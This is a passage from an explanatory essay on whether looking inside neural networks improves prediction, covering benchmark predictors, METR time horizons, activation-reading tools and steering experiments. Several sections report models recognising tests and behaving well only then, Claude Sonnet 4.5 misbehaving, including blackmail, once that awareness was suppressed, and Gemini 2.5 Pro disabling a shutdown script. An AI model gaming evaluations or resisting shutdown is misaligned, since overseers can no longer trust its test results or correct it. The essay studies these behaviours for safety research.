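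If we set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation that mentions only $A$. As long as some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can shorten the list of those that do but never lengthen it.

It is hard to know which questions to ask about a large network, where a backup path may become active only on certain inputs. The example is easier because its two paths are known in advance. The algorithm search on the XOR network used interventions and still accepted more than one formula. The type of intervention also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and giving them activations from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

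Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation. They look to the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a foundation for interpretability. The theory defines when a simple causal account correctly summarises a more detailed one. On their reading, an explanation would have to account for every state of the network, and researchers could leave out a component only if they showed that it has no effect.

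The stricter criteria help only if researchers also limit how they translate between the network and the account. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, a complicated enough translation can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Most researchers allow only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks store features linearly, so the stricter criteria are then only as good as that hypothesis.

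A third option is to accept more than one explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions, and they don't need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour or helps someone control it. Parker similarly judges models by their adequacy for a purpose.

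This pragmatic outlook is reasonable when the competing explanations agree in every case where they will be used. The physicists' equations do, but two circuits may agree on every prompt in a test and differ on the next one. An explanation may also predict every output correctly but mention only one of two parallel paths to a harmful output. If a safety team relies on it and disables only that path, the other can still produce the harmful output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this outlook but keeps the controls, because an explanation that looks useful might also fit a random network.

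Interventions seem to be the best of these remedies when researchers have the model's weights, because they can run as many as their resources allow. An ecologist with two competing explanations of how a forest works has far fewer chances to test which is right.

### Equal predictors and the best explanation

The fact that several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour doesn't support the claim that the best predictor of a network is not its best explanation. That claim requires every model with the top predictive score to fall short as an explanation, so it is harder to satisfy when thousands of models tie for that score. In the example with two paths, the explanation that includes both $A$ and $B$ correctly predicts every output and the results of the interventions, and it also describes the mechanism correctly, so one model is best at both tasks.

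The ties undermine the step from "this account predicts well" to "this account is right". A researcher with 45,543 interpretations of one small network may well have the correct mechanism among them without being able to identify it. How serious this is depends on what the accounts have to predict. The Clock and the Pizza both give correct answers, but they differ in their scores and in how they respond to interventions.

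The ambiguity appears only when researchers leave out most of the weights to get an explanation that people can follow. An explanation that mentions only $A$ doesn't predict the effect of changing $B$, and that change would have shown the explanation to be wrong.

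## Whether looking inside a network improves prediction

Someone who relies on an AI system may only want to know whether it will answer the next question correctly. A statistical model fitted to the system's past successes and failures can often predict this without access to its weights or any account of its mechanism. Predictions based on a network's internals are useful only if they are more accurate than those of such a model, or work where it fails.

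### Predictors fitted to test results

A network's average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is a poor predictor of whether it will answer a particular question correctly, because the average assigns easy and hard questions the same chance of success. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates what each question demands on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

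A language network rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. A 19th number measured how hard each answer was to guess. The researchers then had 15 language networks answer the questions. For each network, they trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict from the 19 numbers whether the network would answer a question correctly.

They compared this with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a random forest given an average of standard word vectors, and the other is a language model with 8 billion weights, retrained to predict success. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure the chance that a predictor ranks a random question the network got right above a random question it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages count the more accurate networks more heavily.

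| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Retrained language network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, a forest fitted to the demand ratings ranks questions no better than the retrained language network does. Once someone has rated the questions, fitting the forest takes four seconds, while retraining the network takes 300 hours. The forest's probabilities are also closer to the observed success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the network. The forest ranks questions better than the network only on new tasks and benchmarks.

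All three predictors get worse out of distribution. The forest's AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, and for o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to their question set, which lacks many combinations of demands and has few questions hard enough to defeat the best networks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for networks such as GPT-4o. That figure resembles the AUROC for GPT-4o on *familiar* tasks, and an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

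### What ability scores explain

Zhou and colleagues also score each network's ability on every scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They say these scores allow causal explanation as well as prediction. In their example, a network with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability, 2, is too low for a demand of 4.

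This explanation is useful to someone who has to choose another network or make the question easier. But an ability of 2 summarises how the network did on earlier questions, so explaining the failure this way is close to saying that the network fails this question because it usually fails questions like it. No ability corresponds to a part of the network, which makes the profile phenomenological in Craver and Kaplan's sense. Two networks with the same profile could have different mechanisms, as the Clock and Pizza networks did despite having the same accuracy.

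The word "causal" is easier to defend for the questions than for the networks, because researchers could raise one demand of a question, hold the others fixed and see whether the AI system succeeds less often. The ability scores don't replace that experiment, because they come from comparing different questions, whose demands are partly correlated.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend separate models for the two jobs. A user can predict success by comparing a network's abilities with a question's demands, but the researchers consider a trained predictor such as the forest better. The ability profile is much easier to read than a forest of decision trees. So even when neither model describes the network's mechanism, the one people find most informative may not predict best.

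### A trend without a cause

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that networks can complete. A network has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own.

METR's original data showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that measurements during 2025 were consistent with that trend. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore predicted the horizon fairly well for a while, without any theory of how networks improve.

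The January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 196 days for the full series but 89 days for the data since 2024. Most of the difference comes from the later starting point, because the old tasks gave 109 days for the same period. The rest comes mainly from METR's revision of its task set, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks. The revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

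The choice between the two rates matters a great deal for a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in the update. One year of further growth gives

$$320 \times 2^{365/196} \approx 1{,}160 \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 320 \times 2^{365/89} \approx 5{,}490 \text{ minutes},$$

which is about 19 hours at the slower rate and 92 at the faster one. The right choice depends on what made progress faster and whether it will last, and the horizons don't contain that information. The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests a cause from outside the data. It links the faster pace to growth in the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and expects progress to slow once that takes up a sizeable share of spending.

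The size of the speed-up in progress is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

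METR later investigated why progress was accelerating at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's report of 5 November, which found that Anthropic's networks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called that share very uncertain. METR needed eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff to make this estimate. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

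That investigation covers a later period and uses a different measure, so it doesn't explain the January table. It also attributes the trend to how a company works and doesn't describe the mechanism of any network. For forecasting future networks, knowing how the company works may be more useful than knowing a network's mechanism.

A trend measured on benchmarks may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on such trends with data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. He argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. He attributes this partly to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks a machine can grade. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which he says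 has not published comparable data, so it doesn't show whether the same gap exists there.

### Networks that recognise tests

Predictors fitted to test results rely on networks behaving the same way in use as in tests. A network that can tell the two apart may behave differently. CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough* relays figures that Anthropic obtained with a tool that turns activations into text and published in May 2026. Signs that Claude recognised a test appeared 26% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% of the time in a test involving destructive code. They appeared less than 1% of the time in real use of Claude.ai.

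A network's ability to recognise tests could bias predictions of its behaviour. For example, a network might misbehave in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 26% of tests, it would misbehave in 0.74% of all tests, a modest underestimate of the real rate. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

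Anthropic's percentages suggest that Claude's activations differ between tests and real use, though how far to trust them depends on how reliable the tool that produced them is. They don't show that Claude behaved differently when it recognised a test. A summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls Claude's awareness of being tested "unverbalized", meaning that Claude's replies did not mention it. Someone who read only the replies could miss it, which is a reason to look at the activations.

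### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether internal evidence improves prediction, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, mainly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Having the model's weights isn't enough to make this prediction, because running a copy of the model gives its answer but doesn't show whether the answer is right.

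They used five tasks. Researchers already had a clear account of the mechanism for two of them:

- *PriceTag* asks whether a price lies between two others.
- *IOI* asks for the name that completes a sentence. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary.

They had only a partial explanation for the other three, which were recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP).

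An account of this kind names one or more intermediate variables. For PriceTag, these are whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers look for a set of directions in the network's activations that carries each variable. They test a candidate by running the network on one prompt while replacing only that part of its activations with values from another prompt. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ are the activations from the two prompts and the rows of $Q$ are the directions, the new activation is

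$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{src}}.$$

The $Q^{\top}Q$ term picks out the part along those directions, and the other term keeps everything else from the base prompt.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses these swaps to judge a new answer.

1. Run the network on the new question and record the part of the activations that carries the variable.
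2. Put that part into runs on several earlier questions that the network answered correctly.
3. Work out from the account what each of those runs should now output, and measure how well the outputs agree.

For instance, if the new price is above the upper limit, putting that value into a run whose answer was "yes" should change the answer to "no". Good agreement indicates that the network computed the variable in its usual way, so its answer to the new question is probably right. Poor agreement suggests that it computed its answer some other way, which Huang and colleagues expect to be less reliable.

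They compared this method with two kinds of baseline. One is a confidence score, which uses the probability the network assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe they trained on activations from right and wrong answers, often at the last token of the prompt. They then changed the prompts in ways that left the task the same but made the network less accurate. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the table, the score before each arrow is for ordinary prompts and the score after it is for changed prompts. The confidence column gives the best of the four versions they tried.

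| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| IOI, language of names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, examples in prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
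| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 0.682 → 0.931 | 0.940 → 0.830 | 0.919 → 0.860 |

On ordinary prompts, probes matched or beat counterfactual simulation on several tasks. But the PriceTag probe, which was the best predictor for that task on ordinary prompts, did little better than guessing when the currency format changed, while counterfactual simulation's score fell by only about 0.05. Across ten tests with changed prompts, two for each task, counterfactual simulation scored best in eight. One exception was UnlearnHP with longer prompts, where a confidence score did better.

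Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in several ways, so its success might not be due to knowledge of the mechanism. A narrower comparison varies only the activations given to the probe. Probes on the activations that carry the causal variables beat probes on other activations in seven of the ten tests. Two tests were nearly tied, and in the last, which reworded the IOI prompts, probes on the other activations did clearly better (0.749 against 0.665). Knowing which activations the network uses therefore helps a simple probe too, though less consistently.

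Accounts that more often predicted the result of a swap correctly also tended to be better at predicting which answers were right, until nearly all the swaps came out as predicted. In this case, that counts against a trade-off between representational fidelity and predictive accuracy. Some activations in early layers were exceptions. Changing them strongly affected the output, but they were poor predictors of correctness, probably because the network computes them easily whether its final answer is right or wrong.

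The method works best where researchers already know the mechanism. On ordinary MMLU questions it did slightly worse than confidence scores, and Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format. Their way of finding variables also assumes that the network stores them linearly. Each prediction takes many runs of the network, one for every earlier question used.

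These results also don't show that internal evidence beats the best behavioural predictors. Huang and colleagues did not test a predictor built on demand ratings, and their scores aren't comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who used far more varied questions. Testing both kinds of predictor on the same questions would be fairly easy, and it would show how much knowing the mechanism improves prediction over a good description of the question alone.

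### Estimating outputs from the weights

Huang and colleagues still had to run the network many times. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, instead wants to predict a network's average behaviour or its very rare outputs by calculating from its weights. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of outperforming random sampling, which is likely to miss rare outputs.

A single neuron shows how weights can replace runs. Take a neuron that multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The neuron's average output is then

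$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.995.$$

The formula gives this average from the two weights alone, while estimating it by sampling would take about 85,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. An estimator has to carry a summary of the activations' distribution, such as means, variances and finer details, from one layer to the next, and errors can accumulate. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports algorithms that estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights and many neurons per layer more efficiently than sampling does.

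The researchers also trained one network to imitate another of a different width, using their estimates instead of sampling to measure the difference between the two. This worked as a demonstration but did not outperform ordinary training. They hope that good estimates for the most advanced networks would let developers catch deceptive alignment during training. A deceptively aligned network behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

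These estimates are a long way from working on trained networks. They are for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and they rely on statistical regularities that hold across such networks. Training creates dependencies among the weights that may break those regularities. The LessWrong version of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction. The "inductive step" would extend it to trained networks, and according to the post, that will probably be much more difficult.

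The organisation is also running a public contest on the random case. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes the task as estimating the average of each of 256 outputs with too little computing power to get good answers by sampling. The contest has two phases, which together offer more than $150,000 in prizes.

The evidence on rare outputs is more mixed. In earlier work, Gabriel Wu tested activation extrapolation, which fits a simple distribution to a network's activations and uses it to estimate how often the network would produce an output too rare to observe. This beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. Importance sampling still runs the network, but on inputs chosen to make the output more likely, and then corrects for that choice. If the chosen inputs make the output 10,000 times as common and 1% of the runs produce it, the estimated true rate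 is one in a million.

The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind the newer work. Under this principle, a "mechanistic" algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. According to the talk's summary, this could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

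"Mechanistic" has a weaker meaning here than in Craver and Kaplan's account of explanation. An algorithm could meet the definition by processing millions of statistics that nobody can interpret, without identifying any part of the network or what that part does. Even complete success would show only that looking inside a network improves prediction, not whether an explanation that people can follow also improves it.

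### Tools that read activations

Other researchers train language networks to describe activations in ordinary words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool behind Anthropic's figures on test recognition. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, trained together with it, estimates the activation from the text alone. The text scores higher when the estimate is closer to the original activation.

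Text from such a tool can help predict what a network will do next. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the text decoded from its activations showed a plan to end the line with "rabbit" before it wrote the word. The researchers also tested the tool on a network they had trained to be misaligned. AI agents with access to the tool did better than baseline methods at finding what was wrong with the network, and could succeed even without its training data.

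This is good evidence that the text contains useful information, but not that every statement in it is true, because the score depends on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation. If the verbaliser wrote "the user is a doctor" whenever a certain pattern appeared, the reconstructor could learn to recover the pattern from that sentence even if the user was a plumber. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that decoded explanations can contain false claims and that they vary with the layer examined. He recommends independent checks before an auditor treats a repeated theme as a finding. The researchers corroborated their own audit findings with other methods.

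This makes the figures on test recognition less certain. The 26% rate could be too high if the verbaliser tends to mention tests whenever the text is a programming problem, or too low if it misses some signs of recognition. Comparing it with the rate in real use is more informative than either number alone, though the gap could also be due to differences in the kinds of text.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. According to Dubach, Anthropic's researchers changed the network's outputs by editing some of the decoded explanations and using them to intervene on it. He takes this as causal evidence in specific examples rather than a complete reading of what the network computes. The verbaliser's explanations also don't describe how earlier layers produced an activation or how later layers use it, which an attribution graph tries to show.

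In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language networks, called oracles, to take in another network's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one test, they had trained a network to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "tree", the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. Oracles also worked on material far from their training data, and they improved with more varied training tasks.

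The Taboo result shows that an oracle can report something the network never outputs. But activations also carry information about the text the network has just processed. If that text mentions leaves and branches, an oracle could recover these hints and guess the word as any player would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle might match a perfect one on a test by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from it.

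One control would be to give the text itself to an ordinary language network and ask it the same questions. If it did equally well, the oracle's answers would not be evidence of anything beyond what someone could learn by reading the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes changes, such as better training conversations and activations from several layers at once, that may partly reduce the problems with current oracles. According to the paper, the largest improvements are likely to come from a better version of the task in which an oracle learns to predict the text before or after an activation. That task rewards recovering the text, so progress on it would make the control more necessary.

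## How interpretability researchers combine prediction and mechanism

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to judge their work. Some want an account so complete that it could replace the part of the network it describes, which would give them one model that both predicts and explains. Others want whatever helps people predict or change what a network does, and are willing to use different models for different jobs.

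### Complete understanding or useful results

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares current methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. Programmers who switch to a proper debugger often find that they had unknowingly made several wrong assumptions. Gao thinks researchers need a similar tool when a network's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, such as when they are trying to tell whether it is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

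Gao also wants knowledge that will carry over to future networks, which will probably look very different from today's. If a safety method works for unknown reasons, nobody can tell when it will stop working. This argument supports looking for general principles more than it supports a complete account of any one network, since even two small networks trained on the same task can use different mechanisms. Gao hopes that thorough study of small networks will reveal recurring patterns that make larger ones easier to understand.

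To measure progress, Gao proposes that researchers describe in words when each feature is active, simulate its activations from the description, and substitute them for the real ones in the network. If performance doesn't drop, the description was right. A similar test checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao says the strictest tests available give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

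Gao sees progress toward simpler explanations. In 2022 researchers explained how a language network picks the right name to complete a sentence by identifying a circuit of over two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new, sparser networks that are easier to read instead of interpreting existing ones. He suggests that "bridges" could tie a sparse network to an existing one for a narrow range of inputs. Researchers would then read the sparse network to explain the existing one's behaviour, so even this programme might use two linked models along the way.

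A commenter on Gao's post says full understanding is unattainable because no person could keep that much detail in mind. Answering a single question perfectly would be just as hard, because it would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

Neel Nanda, the first author of the study of the addition network, has changed his mind about that bet. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team instead chooses proxy tasks, measurable problems on today's networks that stand in for problems expected with future ones. In one such task, researchers secretly train a goal into a network and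 others try to discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first, which often don't involve the network's internals.

For example, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained the behaviour and predicted how to change it without examining the model's activations.

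The team also changed direction because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. Afterwards nobody could say how useful a given reduction in reconstruction error was. The researchers had also predicted that a classifier built on these readable features would generalise better out of distribution, but this was mostly false. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that internal evidence did help out of distribution. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues had tested the causal role of the activations they used, whereas a feature can be readable without playing a causal role in the task.

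Nanda's team assumes that researchers will use several models of an AI system rather than one. It uses predictions to test explanations, but doesn't require an explanation to be the best predictor. It would apply the same standard to complete accounts like Gao's, judging them by their results on tasks.

One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have foreseen the uses of the most important discoveries, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their discoveries before they had a theory. The team allows projects driven by curiosity, but aims to see promising signs within about two weeks and then looks for a task to confirm them. That deadline may suit a fast-moving field, but it would have been too short for work like Darwin's.

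### Whole systems and their levels

In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down method called representation engineering. Researchers find a pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change the network's behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that networks often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to suggest that organisation matters more than individual parts. They think that analysing a complex system at a higher level is often enough to understand or predict it, so they expect one kind of model to do both if researchers build it at the right level.

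Williams and colleagues reply that studying mechanisms doesn't commit anyone to the lowest level. A neuron's firing can be one step in a mechanism, and that step has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, even count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, so part of this dispute is about the name. More importantly, Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about lost edge cases applies to their own method, because a single pattern for honesty leaves out at least as much as a circuit does.

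Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a whole system's parts work together. Most AI explanation tools explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, shows why they find this insufficient. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it easy to predict others like it. An airport weapons scanner could have the same weakness, and nobody can test it on every possible image.

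On this view, one mechanistic account can both explain a system and predict its behaviour in new situations. The CLIP example supports this for one type of error. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the error from the neurons before seeing it, but Kästner and Crook don't say whether the researchers found the neurons or the error first. Their main case, the work on InceptionV1, covers only the network's first five layers, so it is far from an account of a whole system. They also concede that a mechanistic account can't precisely predict every effect of using a network in society, because those effects also depend on its users.

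### Accuracy, simplicity and unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of explanatory virtues separates accuracy, which concerns the data researchers had when they devised an explanation, from fruitfulness, which is the probability the explanation gives to later data. They consider fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness also includes usefulness on some further task, which is what Nanda's team measures. Predicting well is therefore part of explaining well, and a conflict between prediction and explanation becomes a conflict among the virtues of an explanation.

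Accuracy often conflicts with simplicity, for example when researchers choose how many features a transcoder may use at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where improving one means reducing the other. This rules out needlessly inaccurate or complex explanations, but researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

Where the frontier lies also depends on how researchers measure simplicity. Suppose, with invented figures, that one autoencoder has 1,024 features and uses 20 of them to describe an activation, while another has about a million and uses 12. The larger one is simpler if researchers count active features. But it takes 10 bits to identify one feature out of 1,024 and 20 bits to identify one out of a million, so identifying the active features takes 200 bits in the smaller autoencoder and 240 in the larger,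 which makes the smaller one simpler by description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching from the number of features to description length avoided unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones and gave a principled way to choose an autoencoder's size.

Most interpretability methods do little for unification, the merit of connecting separate observations, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and don't favour circuits that share parts. Unification can conflict with both of the other merits. Suppose researchers have two circuits of ten parts, each of which predicts 99% of a network's outputs on a different task. They could replace both with a joint account that uses eleven parts for each task, eight of them shared, and predicts 97% of the outputs.

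The joint account has 14 parts instead of 20, and shows what the tasks have in common. But it is less accurate, and anyone interested in only one task has to follow 11 parts instead of 10. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no rule for weighing these merits, and they regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about which account of it is best.

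### Behaviour across settings

An account that fits a network in one setting may fail in another. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think this makes internal methods too fragile to establish on their own whether a network has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers who look for beliefs usually search for an internal state that is mostly accurate, fits with the network's other beliefs, occurs across many subjects and guides what the network does. Many test for such states with probes that sort statements into true and false.

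One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Later researchers found two directions that together did better. But Friedman and Duede's main objection would apply even to a perfect probe. A person can *accept* a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it, as a lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance depends on what is at stake while belief responds to evidence. A probe that detects whether a claim is treated as true in one setting can't distinguish acceptance from belief.

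Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour while varying the network's weights or standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They borrow the idea from neuroscience. Biologists studying electric fish first applied electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce narrower signals. When they applied those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

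Their proposal assumes several models, with researchers using behavioural findings to decide which mechanisms to look for. Their two examples help to predict behaviour, but they don't reach the mechanisms, so they don't show how to combine behavioural and internal evidence. In one, Geng and colleagues asked language networks for their views, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the networks debated the subject or read about it, their stated views and their choices both shifted. In the other, Sui and colleagues found that made-up answers tend to read more like stories, so a story-like answer deserves extra checking.

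Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour observed in one setting may not carry over to another. This limitation is serious if a network can recognise tests, because all test settings then share a feature that real use lacks.

### A network that recognised its tests

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind's post, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. A rate of 0% could mean either that the network was well behaved everywhere or that it recognised the tests and behaved well in order to pass.

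Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic separated the two possibilities by changing the network's activations. The team used a steering vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to some concept, here awareness of being evaluated. It derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The usual way to do this is to take the activations from one prompt that suggests a test and another that suggests real use, and to calculate the difference,

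$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}.$$

Subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the network runs should make it act as if the situation were real. When the team repeated the tests this way, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders, a method the field had worked on for years, did no better than this one vector.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise if there were many tests. If the true rate were 8%, only about one in 4,000 sets of 100 independent tests would show no misbehaviour. Side effects are a bigger worry, because changing activations can disrupt a network, which might then misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind's team says that ruling this out is a core difficulty.

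There is some evidence that side effects of steering did not cause the blackmail. Unlike the effective vector, several other steering vectors did not lead the network to blackmail anyone, so disturbing the activations is not enough to cause blackmail. But these vectors completely stopped the network from mentioning that it was being tested, which complicates the explanation. The network may have kept recognising the tests without saying so, or the effective vector may have changed something besides recognition.

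Researchers could also mislead themselves by trying vectors until one produced misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team advises choosing a vector by how well it suppresses the model's awareness of the test, not by its effect on misbehaviour.

The 8% figure could also be too low or too high as a prediction. The vector only partly suppressed the network's recognition of tests. If the network still recognised half of them and always behaved well in those, it misbehaved in 16% of the others. The rate in ordinary conversations could be far lower, because the tests create situations in which misbehaviour is tempting.

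### Which model predicted and which explained

The first predictor was the original test results. Extrapolating from them would have led to a prediction of no misbehaviour in similar situations in real use. The explanation was a single causal claim, that recognising a test makes the network choose the most ethical action. This implies that misbehaviour should rise when recognition falls, but not by how much. Even the direction of the change was partly a discovery, since Lindsey's team began by asking what would happen if it steered the network towards treating its situation as real use.

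The number came from a test of the altered network. Anthropic used this network as a model of how the *unaltered* network would behave in a real situation, much as a mouse can be a model of a human patient. The altered network gave a definite prediction but no explanation, because its weights were as unreadable as before.

The prediction and the explanation both depended on the steering vector. It was the researchers' best guess at how the network represents "this is a test", which was the proposed cause of the behaviour. They also subtracted it to approximate how the network would behave in real use. If the vector actually represents something else, the explanation loses its main support. The 8% figure would still be correct for the altered network, but there would be little reason to expect the same figure for the unaltered network in real use.

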